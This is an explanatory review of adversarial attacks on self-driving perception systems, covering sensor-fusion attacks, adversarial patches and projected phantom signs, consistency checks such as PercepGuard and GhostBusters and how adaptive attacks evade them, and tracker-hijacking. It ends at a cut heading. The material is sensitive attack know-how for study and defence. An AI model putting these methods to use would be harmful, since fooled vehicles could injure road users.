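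Of these tests, only the simulation included braking. In the miniature test, the cone was less than a sixth of its normal size and stood on a road printed on sheets of paper. Nobody drove a real car with both sensors towards a full-size cone. The physical results are therefore good evidence that the shape still works after printing, but weaker evidence that it would work against a moving car.

Hitting a normal traffic cone might not do much harm, but Cao and colleagues point out that an attacker could fill the cone with metal or put nails behind it.

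The researchers tried several defences. Smoothing the inputs lowered the cone attack's success rate to 66% without making the detectors miss normal cones, and retraining the camera detector on altered benches lowered the bench attack's success rate to 69%. Neither test used an attack adapted to the defence, and the researchers expect such an attack could get past the smoothing.

### Attacking one sensor

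MSF-ADV had to fool both detectors because it was meant to work under any fusion rule. With early fusion, an attacker may need to target only one sensor. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a coloured object on the roof of a car. For each collection of vehicles, they optimised the shape and colours of a single object to make a detector miss the car underneath. The detector combined camera and LiDAR features, and they compared it with a LiDAR-only detector on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger collection from North American cities. The table gives the share of previously detected cars that each detector missed once the object was added.

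| Detector | Object designed to mislead | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Neither (random object) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both | 32.8% | 43.2% |

Adding the camera helped a great deal against an object designed to mislead only the LiDAR. On KITTI, it cut the share of hidden cars from 31.9% to 8.0%, which is not much more than a random object hid. But the camera also gave attackers an easier target. On XENITH, an attacker who could target either sensor hid 43.2% of the cars from the fused detector, compared with 23.8% from the LiDAR-only one.

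The object also made the detector report vehicles that weren't there, sometimes far from the object. The detector combines the sensors by assigning image features to LiDAR points in the same direction. A point just beside the object in the image may be tens of metres behind it on the road, so a small alignment error can attach the object's features to a distant point. Such errors also occur without an attacker, because the LiDAR scans continuously while the camera captures a whole image at once.

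Cheng and colleagues attacked six newer fusion models through the camera and left the LiDAR data unaltered. In one test, they digitally placed a one-metre-square adversarial patch on the back of a car. In another, they placed a larger patch on the road 7 metres ahead to make the models miss nearby objects. The table gives the confidence score for the car and the mean average precision for the objects around the road patch.

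| Model | Car score, no patch | Patch on car | Precision, no patch | Patch on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
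| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

The patch on the car lowered the average score of the six fusion models from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 needed to report an object. The clean LiDAR data helped only a little, since the score fell by 79% on average, compared with 90% for the model without LiDAR.

This happened even though the LiDAR contributes most of these models' accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues added random noise to one sensor at a time, noise in the LiDAR data reduced accuracy far more than noise in the images did. A sensor's importance in ordinary driving is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an attacker can do through it.

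The patch on the road affected only the two BEVFusion models. The other four were unaffected, but so was the camera-only model, so LiDAR can't be credited for their resistance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the network that processes the images. Both BEVFusion models use a transformer, which lets a distant patch influence how they process an object. Most of the unaffected models use a convolutional network. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, the parts of the image most sensitive to attack were more concentrated on the objects.

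These attacks weaken with distance. A road patch of 3 by 5 metres worked well up to 9 metres away but had almost no effect at 10. A half-metre patch on a car reduced the car's score from 0.711 to 0.146 at 5 metres, but only from 0.655 to 0.626 at 15 metres. A car travelling at speed would probably have detected the vehicle ahead before such a small patch took effect.

The physical evidence is also incomplete. The researchers printed the road patch, photographed three people near it with a phone and inserted the photographs into recorded driving data. The people's average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. But the LiDAR data came from the original recording, in which other people had stood in similar places, so the photographs and LiDAR data came from different scenes.

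The frustum attack showed that false LiDAR points alone can also mislead a fused system.

### What fusion costs the attacker

A second sensor can still help. Tu and colleagues' LiDAR results show that it can stop most of an attack designed for the other sensor. Targeting both at once also takes more work. For MSF-ADV, the attacker needed full knowledge of two detectors and a way to simulate how one shape would appear to both.

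Attacks that send false signals to several sensors have further practical problems. Khan and colleagues propose using an infrared laser to project a pedestrian-like pattern into the camera while adding false LiDAR points in the same place. The attacker would need a clear line of sight, rough knowledge of how the two sensors line up, and timing accurate to between 10 and 50 milliseconds. At 30 miles an hour, a car moves 67 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, so a larger timing error could separate the projected pattern from the false LiDAR points. Many car cameras also have filters that block most infrared light.

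Khan and colleagues simulated the effects of this attack by adding a picture of a pedestrian and a cluster of points to KITTI data. The detector reported the fake pedestrian with a score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the example they show. This is weak evidence about fusion because the original version of their detector, PointPillars, uses only LiDAR data, although they describe it as a fusion model. A LiDAR-only detector could report the pedestrian whether or not the camera had been fooled.

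Training can restore some of the benefit of having two sensors. Tu and colleagues used adversarial training on their fused detector, updating the roof object as the detector learned. On XENITH, the share of hidden cars fell from 43.2% to 7.8%, and adding a component that filters the image features reduced it to 3.6%. The detector's average precision on unaltered scenes fell only from 84.6 to 84.0. False detections were harder to prevent, and the share of attacks that caused at least one fell from 11.8% to 7.5%. Tu and colleagues warn that this training may not work against other kinds of perturbation, and they think better ways of combining the sensors would help more generally.

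### Which designs keep the benefit of a clean sensor

Late fusion can keep the full benefit of a clean sensor if the system accepts any object that either sensor detects. If a sticker hides a parked van from the camera detector, the LiDAR detector still detects the van because it never processes the image, and the system will brake. The same rule protects against a laser that hides the van from the LiDAR, if the camera can detect the van and estimate its distance well enough.

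If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an object, a false detection from either one will make it brake. If each sensor reports one imaginary object every 1,000 kilometres, the car will brake unnecessarily about twice over that distance, and an attacker can cause more false braking by fooling either sensor. The car can reduce the harm by slowing down when only one sensor reports an object and braking hard when both do.

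Giving one sensor priority removes much of the protection gained by adding others. Cheng and colleagues think earlier LiDAR-only attacks on Apollo succeeded because Apollo gave more weight to its LiDAR results. If a system always uses the LiDAR result when the sensors disagree, an attacker who can fool the LiDAR doesn't need to fool the camera.

Requiring two of three sensors to agree would protect against both hidden and fake objects if the attacker could corrupt only one sensor. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or cameras in very different positions, but tested neither. The third sensor would have to detect the same objects as the other two and be hard to fool with the same trick. Foil-wrapped objects that mislead cameras, LiDAR and radar together would defeat this defence.

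Early fusion gives no such guarantee, because the corrupted data affect the features that every decision depends on. Adversarial training and image networks that focus on small areas can limit the damage, but we have to measure how much they help against each attack. Waymo's single encoder for camera, LiDAR and radar data raises the same concern in principle, although none of these experiments tested it.

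This comparison rests more on how the designs work than on direct tests. Cheng and colleagues did not attack late fusion, and Cao and colleagues counted only attacks that would defeat late fusion under any rule. Nobody in these studies tested the same single-sensor attack on both early fusion and an either-sensor rule.

Few studies test fusion directly. Only 7 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed test attacks on it, and some of those target just one sensor. Sixteen propose fusion as a defence, often without checking that it would stop the attack in question. Only 15 of the 48 include real-world tests. Khan and colleagues also found no studies of attacks that degrade perception gradually, for example by slowly corrupting a LiDAR's calibration. Such an attack could be hard for any voting rule to catch, because each small change might stay within the differences the system normally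 tolerates between sensors.

Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage of tests partly to the cost of attacking several sensors at once, which requires synchronised equipment and expertise in several fields. Few academic researchers can examine the fusion software in commercial cars, either. The small number of published attacks on such systems is therefore weak evidence of how well they would resist one.

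## Can a check against independent evidence catch the error?

A consistency check can be much simpler than a second detector, because it only has to detect a conflict rather than repeat the first detector's job. How hard the check is to fool depends largely on where its evidence comes from.

| Source of evidence | Example of a conflict | What the attacker must also control |
|---|---|---|
| The same image | A "stop sign" has bricks showing through it | The sign's surface and lighting |
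| Another task's model | One model finds a car where another finds empty road | Both models' outputs |
| Scene context | A speed limit sign stands in the middle of a junction | How the system interprets the surroundings |
| Later frames | A "person" keeps pace with traffic at 40 miles an hour | The object's apparent motion |
| A map | The camera finds no sign where the map has one | The map or the car's estimate of its position |
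| Another vehicle | The car ahead reports hard braking, but the camera shows it moving steadily | That vehicle's messages |
| Physics | Laser beams pass through a supposedly solid car | Enough of the sensor's signal to look physically possible |

### A person who moves like a car

An attacker could mount a screen on the back of a car and display an adversarial patch that makes the vehicle behind label the car as a person. On a motorway, that vehicle might then brake hard. But the "person" would still move like a car. Man, Muller and colleagues used this mismatch between label and motion to build a check called PercepGuard, described in *That Person Moves Like A Car*.

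In each frame, the tracker draws a box around an object. PercepGuard takes the height and width of this box and the two coordinates of its centre. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward, predicts the type of object from these numbers. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It never processes the pixels, so it works the same way whether the false label comes from a sticker, a projector or interference with the camera.

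The network needed about five frames, which Man and colleagues put at 0.17 seconds for a camera recording 30 frames a second. Their videos had only five frames a second, so the network had seen most of a second of movement. It raised false alarms on 5% of unaltered objects in real driving videos and 8% in simulated ones.

The table gives the share of mislabelled cars that PercepGuard caught. Unless the table gives a larger area, the attacker could change a 60-by-60-pixel square in a 416-by-416 image, enough to cover the back of most cars.

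| Videos | Attack | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Ignores PercepGuard | 100% |
| Real | Designed to evade PercepGuard | 85.7% |
| Real | Same, with over half the image altered | 42.4% |
| Simulated, with speed data | Designed to evade PercepGuard | 99.4% |
| Simulated, with speed data | Same, with the car's speed sensor also corrupted | 85.3% |
| Simulated, with speed data | Same, with the speed sensor and LiDAR both corrupted | 72.7% |

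The adaptive attack changed the shape of the box as well as the label. When one car follows another at 30 miles an hour, the car in front hardly moves in the picture, much like a pedestrian seen from a stationary car. Making the box tall and narrow could therefore be enough to make the car pass for a pedestrian. Including the following car's own speed in the check catches the error, because a pedestrian can't keep up with a car at 30 miles an hour.

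Man and colleagues credit the speed data with raising detection from 86% to 99%, but the 86% comes from real videos and the 99% from simulated ones, so some of the improvement may come from the change of videos. The lower detection rates with corrupted sensors are better evidence that the speed data matters, since those tests all used simulated videos. An attacker would need equipment within a few centimetres of the car to interfere with its speed sensor.

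They also tested the system on roads and in a car park, using a television on the back of a pickup truck and a projector in the car behind. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. It missed the other two, which happened when both vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

Later attacks did much better by making the motion look right. *FlyTrap* (2025) targets camera systems that follow a chosen object and tries to draw them closer to it. A version designed for consistency over space and time cut PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8%, below its 5% false-alarm rate on unaltered objects. The test used the original network with box positions only, so adding the speed data might have improved detection.

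*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts an object's bounding boxes without changing its label, so that the car predicts the wrong path for the object. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. Man and colleagues designed it to detect false labels, so the low detection rate mostly reflects a limit on what the method covers. PercepGuard also can't detect an attack that hides an object completely, because there is no box to check.

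Later frames are weak evidence if the same perturbation affects all of them. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) presents a camouflage pattern that stays still but looks different from each angle. As a car approaches, the estimated position of the camouflaged object drifts smoothly, so each frame is consistent with the last, and the car brakes in response to movement that never happened.

The timing of the attack matters too. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes a language model that compares successive descriptions of a scene. In one case study, the car had identified a stop sign in three frames before the attacker changed its label to a speed limit, and the language model detected the change. A sticker would usually be on the sign from the first frame, so there would be no earlier correct label to compare with.

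### A committee for projected signs

*Phantom of the ADAS* covers a different problem, in which a projector or advertising screen shows an image of a road sign or person for a fraction of a second. These "phantoms" fooled two commercial driver-assistance systems. In one demonstration, a stop sign that appeared for half a second in an advertisement made a Tesla stop in the road.

The proposed defence, GhostBusters, uses four small networks. One checks whether the sign is unusually bright, since a projected sign gives off more light than a real one. Another examines the surface for leaves or bricks showing through. A third receives only the surroundings, with the sign masked out, and checks whether a sign belongs there. The fourth estimates depth from how parts of the picture move between frames. A fifth network combines their internal features to decide whether the sign is real.

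GhostBusters detected 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms. But its test set of 5,108 images of real and projected signs was too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate. Even if every image had shown a real sign, the absence of false alarms would only make it likely that the true rate was below about 0.06%. At 10 frames a second, that would still allow 21 false alarms per hour with a sign in view.

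The committee also resisted eight standard white-box attacks better than its individual members did. Someone using a projector has limited control over brightness and depth, which makes this defence harder to evade than the test on digital images alone suggests. But all four networks depend on one camera, and they check for signs of projection. A convincing printed stop sign in a plausible place would probably pass.

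### Making the whole scene agree

Scene context seems harder to fake than one object. A speed limit sign rarely stands at a junction, so if a perturbation makes a system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the system can detect the attack from the junction. SCEME, a context check from 2020, learned such relationships from ordinary pictures.

SCEME works with a detector that proposes many regions of an image and labels each one. For each region, SCEME builds a list of features that reflect the other regions and the whole scene. Each label has its own autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, and SCEME passes the list to the one for the region's label. The "speed limit" autoencoder has learned to reconstruct the usual surroundings of speed limit signs, so it reconstructs a junction badly. SCEME marks a region as suspicious when the reconstruction error is large.

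SCEME detected existing attacks with an AUC above 0.95. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, then designed an attack for this check. They wanted a small perturbation δ that gave the object a chosen wrong label ȳ and also kept the reconstruction error low:

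$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\tau}\ L_{\text{label}}(x+\delta,\bar y)+\alpha\,L_{\text{context}}(x+\delta)$$

The weight α balances the two aims. Yin and colleagues couldn't follow the gradient of this formula directly, because the autoencoder changes whenever the label does and the check is not connected to the detector. So they split the search into three steps. First, they perturbed the image until the detector labelled the stop sign a speed limit sign. Then, without changing the image, they adjusted the context features until the autoencoders reconstructed them well. Finally, they searched for pixel changes that would produce both the wrong label and the adjusted features.

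In most tests, the attack fooled the detector over 85% of the time and evaded the context check over 80% of the time. The junction could look unchanged to a person, because the attack only had to change the features the network computed from it. This weakness affects any check that uses a neural network to extract its evidence from the attacked image. The attack altered digital files and could spread its changes across the whole picture, whereas an attacker with only a sticker would have much less control over the features of the surroundings.

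A check on the parts of an object may be harder to satisfy. In *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object trackers.

### Two tasks and three cameras

Many cars already run several vision models on each image, so comparing their outputs costs little extra. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared an object detector, which draws boxes, with a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. Two findings match if they have the same label and overlap enough. If the models find *n*₁ and *n*₂ objects and *m* of them match, the consistency score simplifies to

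$$C=\frac{2m}{n_1+n_2}$$

A score below a chosen threshold triggers an alarm. Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images, with perturbations limited to an L∞ norm of 16/255. The AUC exceeded 0.85 for every pair and reached 0.999 for the best.

The pairs that were best at detecting attacks used similar networks, although redundancy requires dissimilar ones. A perturbation made for one model often caused errors in a similar model too, but the two outputs disagreed because they contained different false objects. Such a pair can detect that something is wrong, but it leaves the car without a reliable output.

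Chen and colleagues tested their check against adaptive attacks. The strongest was designed to fool both models while making their outputs agree. The table shows its effect on each model's mean average precision (here on a scale from 0 to 100) and on the consistency score.

| Attack | Detector's precision | Segmentation model's precision | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
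| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, with matching outputs | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The AUC against the adaptive attack was still 0.95, which is good, but the attack tried to disrupt the whole image, and few real attackers need to do that. Suppose both models normally find the same ten objects, and a perturbation hides only the stop sign, and only from the detector. The score is then 18/19, or 0.95, higher than the average for clean images. Chen and colleagues report that their check detected a physical adversarial patch aimed at traffic signs, so it can catch some local attacks. An adaptive attack that hid a single object would be a much better test of how well the check protects a car.

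In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compared pictures from three cameras with overlapping views, and compared each picture with the one before it. Their network classifies the input as normal, blurred by sound, striped by electromagnetic interference, or containing digitally added ghost objects. They trained it on examples of all three attacks.

They did not test it against adaptive attacks. They assume an attacker who can't query the driving system or see its parameters, and they argue that adaptive attacks may take too much computation to be practical against a moving car. This argument is fairly plausible for sound and electromagnetic interference, which give the attacker only crude control over the image. It is less convincing for the ghost objects, because an attacker could compute the perturbation in advance.

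### A detector can be turned into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, if computing time is ignored, detecting a perturbed image is easier than labelling it correctly by only a factor of two in the size of the perturbation.

A detector is robust up to distance ε if it labels the clean image *x* correctly and, for any perturbed image within ε of *x*, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr used such a detector to build a classifier that always gives an answer and is robust up to ε/2.

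An attacker moves *x* by at most ε/2, to a new image *x̂*. If the detector accepts *x̂*, the classifier uses its label. If not, the classifier searches every image within ε/2 of *x̂* until it finds one, *x*′, that the detector accepts. Such an image must exist, because *x* itself is within that distance. The label of *x*′ must also be correct, because

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

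and the detector never gives a wrong label within ε of *x*. The classifier doesn't know which image was the original, but any accepted image it finds will have the right label.

The search could take longer than the age of the universe, so this classifier would be impractical in a car. The theorem still helps in judging whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. The construction needs no new training data, and nobody knows how to make a model much more robust just by using more computing time when it runs. A detector that performs far better at ε than the best classifiers do at ε/2 would therefore be a major breakthrough.

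Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found claims of this kind for 12 of them. One detector's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% under attacks with an L2 limit of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at a limit of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 12 detectors' designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of the detectors.

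Certified defences fit the theorem closely. At the time, one certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

The theorem does not apply to adversarial patches. Its proof combines two small changes into one change of at most twice the size, but two small patches in opposite corners of an image do not form one larger patch.

The conclusion also changes if the check uses evidence *z*, such as a map or a LiDAR reading, that the attacker can't alter. The construction then produces a classifier that uses *z* as well. That classifier may be very robust without any breakthrough in image recognition, since a map that shows a stop sign at the junction already contains the answer, so comparing it with image-only classifiers no longer shows that the detector's claims are implausible. The theorem therefore gives a reason to distrust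 checks based only on the attacked image, but not checks that also use *z*.

### Evidence the attacker hasn't changed

Independent evidence still has to be precise enough to reveal the error. In the frustum attack, false LiDAR points line up with a real car in the camera image. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) calculated in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* that an attacker could shift a car's LiDAR position by more than 40 metres while its bounding box still overlapped the camera's by over 90%.

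One proposed check compares relationships between objects instead of bounding boxes. The system makes one list of relationships from the camera image, such as "the van is in front of the truck", and another from the LiDAR positions. If an attack makes the van appear to be behind the truck, the lists conflict. The check was demonstrated on a few scenes, but its detection and false-alarm rates weren't measured. It needs another object nearby, and an attacker might choose a false position that keeps all the relationships the same.

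A map is a useful check because a sticker on the road can't change it. Man and colleagues suggest using road layouts and speed limits to judge whether an object's movement is plausible. But maps go out of date, and road crews put up temporary signs. If the map shows a stop sign that the perception system doesn't detect, the cause could be an attack, a recent change to the junction or a van blocking the view.

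Messages from other vehicles can report things that a car's own sensors can't detect. Under the main standards, cars broadcast their position, speed and braking up to ten times a second. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, points out that the digital signature on a message proves who sent it but not that its contents are true. A hacked car with valid credentials can report emergency braking that never happened. Medam proposes comparing such messages with readings from the receiving car's sensors, but has not tested the design.

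### A simple detector that can overrule a learned one

Physical evidence can also come from a second detector simple enough for engineers to analyse completely. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the driving system failed to detect a vehicle or barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person.

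A car doesn't need to classify an obstacle to avoid hitting it. If *O*₁ to *O*ₘ are the areas that the obstacles occupy, the car's position *x*ₜ only has to satisfy

$$x_t\notin O_1\cup O_2\cup\dots\cup O_M$$

The condition depends on the combined area and would not change if a pedestrian and a van swapped labels. Bansal and colleagues therefore left classification out of their safety layer. They used Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that separates out the LiDAR points on the ground and groups the rest into obstacles. It uses geometry instead of training data and processed about 170,000 points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a small onboard computer.

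The learned detector still handles normal driving. If it misses an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, the safety layer overrides the detector and takes corrective action.

Bansal and colleagues analysed the conditions under which the simple algorithm must detect an obstacle. In their introductory example, an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* is detectable if

$$y\ge ax+b$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the LiDAR. Suppose *a* is 0.01 and *b* is zero. The system is then certain to detect a 30-centimetre obstacle within 30 metres. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop within that distance from about 36 miles an hour. For a 10-centimetre obstacle, the range is 10 metres and the speed limit is about 19 miles an hour. The guarantee thus tells the car how fast it may drive.

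The check depends on valid LiDAR data. Bansal and colleagues tested the system in simulation by making the learned detector miss obstacles, not by attacking the sensors. The altered traffic cone that fooled two learned detectors would probably have less effect on Depth Clustering, because the cone still reflects the laser and the algorithm has no learned features to exploit. But an attacker who scatters a real car's LiDAR points could hide the car from Depth Clustering too. False points might be even more effective than they were without the check, since any solid-looking cluster could count as an obstacle.

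The safety layer also can't recognise a stop sign, so it couldn't make the car obey one. It could still prevent a collision with a vehicle crossing the junction if it detected that vehicle early enough.

### 360 false alarms an hour

At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so even a check that raises a false alarm on 1% of frames would do so 360 times an hour. PercepGuard's 5% rate applies to tracked objects instead of frames, so a car that tracks 20 new objects a minute would have one false alarm a minute.

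Requiring several failures in a row would reduce false alarms less than it would if false failures were independent, because successive frames are nearly identical. A strange shadow that confuses the check in one frame will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. If false failures were independent, three consecutive ones would start in only about one frame in a million, or once every 28 hours of driving.

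Let *N* be the number of frames, *p* the share with a false failure, and *r* the probability that a false failure is followed by another in the next frame. If that probability depends only on the current frame, the expected number of runs lasting at least *k* frames is

$$A=N\,p\,(1-r)\,r^{\,k-1}$$

The table counts each run as one alarm, with *N* at 36,000 and *p* at 1%.

| Chance that a false failure repeats in the next frame | One failure needed | Three in a row | Ten in a row |
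|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 356 an hour | 0.04 | almost 0 |
| 50% | 180 | 45 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 36 | 29 | 14 |

When frames are strongly correlated, requiring three failures before raising an alarm removes only a fifth of the alarms. Requiring ten takes about a second. In that time, a car at 30 miles an hour travels 13 metres, and it needs about 15 metres to stop. A phantom that lasts half a second would also disappear before the alarm.

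Man and colleagues found that, for SCEME, an alarm based on the share of suspicious frames worked better than one based on the longest unbroken run of them. Evidence that fails for different reasons should help more than extra frames, since a shadow that causes a camera error doesn't affect the LiDAR.

Attacks are also rare, so most alarms will be false even with a very good check. Suppose a car meets one attack every 1,000 hours, and the check catches it but also raises one false alarm every 28 hours. There would be about 36 false alarms for each real attack.

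### After the alarm

An alarm doesn't identify what is actually there. If the system responds by deleting the suspicious object, a false alarm can remove a real pedestrian from the car's detections, and an attacker can trigger the check on purpose, as with CARLO. Man and colleagues recommend warning the planner about the conflict instead of instructing it to ignore the object.

The planner then has to weigh the two possible mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that the object is real and in the car's path. Braking is the better choice if

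$$q>\frac{C_{\text{brake}}}{C_{\text{brake}}+C_{\text{hit}}}$$

where the two costs are those of braking for nothing and of hitting something real. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad, the car should brake even when there is only a 0.1% chance that the object is real. Needless hard braking in dense traffic is much more costly than easing off on an empty road, so a mild response makes sense at a lower probability than an emergency stop does.

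Sahu and colleagues suggest that the car could come to a safe halt after an alarm. This may work for a delivery robot on a pavement. But if every alarm stops the car, an attacker can stop it by triggering the check, without having to fool the detector. Stopping in a motorway lane can also cause the kind of crash the check was meant to prevent.

In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue that stopping for everything a simple sensor detects would make a car nearly useless. A car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and a laser alone can't always tell them apart. Perception Simplex avoids some unnecessary stops by reacting only to obstacles that the car could hit before it can stop, but this leaves the car less time to respond gently.

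A graded response fits these constraints better. After one failed check, the car could increase its following distance and keep the disputed object in its model of the scene. If other evidence supported the alarm, it could slow further and look for a safe place to stop. It would brake hard only if a collision was imminent and the evidence for a real obstacle was strong enough.

The response also has to work when the correct answer isn't available. If an object is outside the detector's known categories, running the detector again won't supply the right label, and Ferreira and colleagues advise against a recovery plan that depends on getting one. They also found that most research on safety monitors is about detecting errors, so there is much less evidence about which response is safest.

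## Does fooling the model make the whole system fail?

Researchers usually report how often an attack fools a detector on single images, but a car can misread a frame and still drive correctly. For an altered stop sign to cause a crash, the detector has to keep missing the sign, the tracker has to drop it or never register it, the planner has to choose a path without a stop, and another vehicle has to be in the way. Some stages can also make the error worse.

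### How a tracker filters brief errors

A tracker typically starts following an object after *H* consecutive detections and drops it after *R* consecutive misses. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended settings of *H* = 6 and *R* = 60 for a camera recording 30 frames a second. With these settings, a false stop sign that appears for only five frames never reaches the planner. A real sign that the tracker already follows can go undetected for 59 frames, almost two seconds, without being dropped.

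If an attack fools the detector on a share *p* of frames, independently, the chance that it succeeds on *R* frames in a row is

$$P(R\text{ misses in a row})=p^R$$

With *R* at 60, an attack that fools the detector in 90% of frames has a 0.2% chance of causing 60 misses in a row, and one that fools it in 98% of frames has a 30% chance. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack on the detector alone needs a success rate above 98%, which no published attack had reached at the time. But many trackers drop an object after fewer misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues list settings of six misses for Apollo and five for Autoware, and with six misses the 90% attack succeeds 53% of the time. Real errors also tend to come in runs, which helps the attacker.

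The long wait before deletion protects only objects that the tracker already follows. If the sticker is on the sign before the car arrives, the attacker only has to prevent an unbroken run of six detections. If the detector finds the sign in a random half of the frames, the tracker has a 37% chance of registering it within two seconds.

An attacker can also take over an existing track. Suppose a tracker follows a car whose box is 100 pixels wide and stays still in the image. The tracker matches a new detection to the car if the detected and predicted boxes overlap by at least 30%, measured as their shared area divided by their combined area. For one frame, an adversarial patch hides the real box and creates a false one 30 pixels to the right. The overlap is 54%, so the tracker accepts the false box and estimates that the car is moving right at 30 pixels a frame. In the next frame, it predicts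 a box 60 pixels from the car's true position. The real detection returns, but it overlaps the predicted box by only 25%, so the tracker doesn't match it to the track.

The tracker in this example relies entirely on each new detection. A tracker that gives more weight to its own prediction takes longer to mislead. Jia and colleagues needed to attack two or three frames on average. Attacking three frames worked nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object worked at most 25% of the time. They ran the attacks digitally on 20 recorded driving clips and counted a success when the real object no longer matched any existing track, so these figures are not crash rates.

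After the attack, the false track can last for up to 60 frames, while the real car needs six detections to get a new track. A parked car could therefore seem to pull out in front of the vehicle for two seconds. The false track persists because the system is set to keep tracks through brief missed detections, so that it doesn't lose real objects.

### Attacks that fooled detectors but not the car

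Wang, Luo and colleagues tested the effect on driving by printing stop signs with three published attacks and filming them from the roadside. They measured how often four detectors found the signs at each distance, then made a simulated car detect signs at the same rates. The car had a tracker, Apollo's planner and a controller, and drove at 25 to 35 miles an hour.

The attacks made the detectors miss the stop sign 5% to 71% of the time, averaged over distances up to 45 metres. None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line at speeds where it reliably stopped for an unaltered sign.

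The 71% figure, for YOLO v2, is especially misleading. By the same measure, that detector missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time because it couldn't find the sign beyond 20 metres, so the attack added only about five percentage points. Under another attack, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. That range is just outside the car's stopping distance at 30 miles an hour, so the car was already tracking the sign when it had to brake.

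Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole system. They concentrated on distances at which the car could see the sign and still had room to stop. They also corrected the mix of sign sizes used to generate the pattern. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears *s* = *fL*/*D* pixels wide, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. A car at a constant speed *v*, recording *η* frames a second, therefore collects

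$$\frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta fL}{v\,s^2}$$

frames for each pixel of width. It sees a sign 40 pixels wide for four times as many frames, per pixel of width, as one 80 pixels wide. Earlier attackers had given all sizes equal weight.

The table compares the original and redesigned attacks. "Critical misses" are the share of missed frames at distances that affect whether the car can stop.

| Detector | Critical misses, original | Critical misses, redesigned | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
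|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 33.1% | 84.6% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 33.8% | 65.6% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| YOLO v5 | 26.6% | 57.4% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The system had been protected because the old attacks didn't match the car's braking distance, and most of that protection disappeared once someone designed attacks for that distance.

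Even the original result depended on how hard the car braked. At 35 miles an hour, one original attack caused no violations when the car braked at 6 metres per second squared. When it braked at 3.4, the attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Gentler braking raises the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36, so the car has to detect the sign from farther away, where it looks smaller and is easier to hide.

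Pedestrians had less protection. An existing adversarial T-shirt, made without any model of the car, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version raised this to 82%. The stop-sign result therefore does not show that attacks on detectors are generally harmless. In both sets of tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and neither set involved a real car.

### Commercial cars that remember signs

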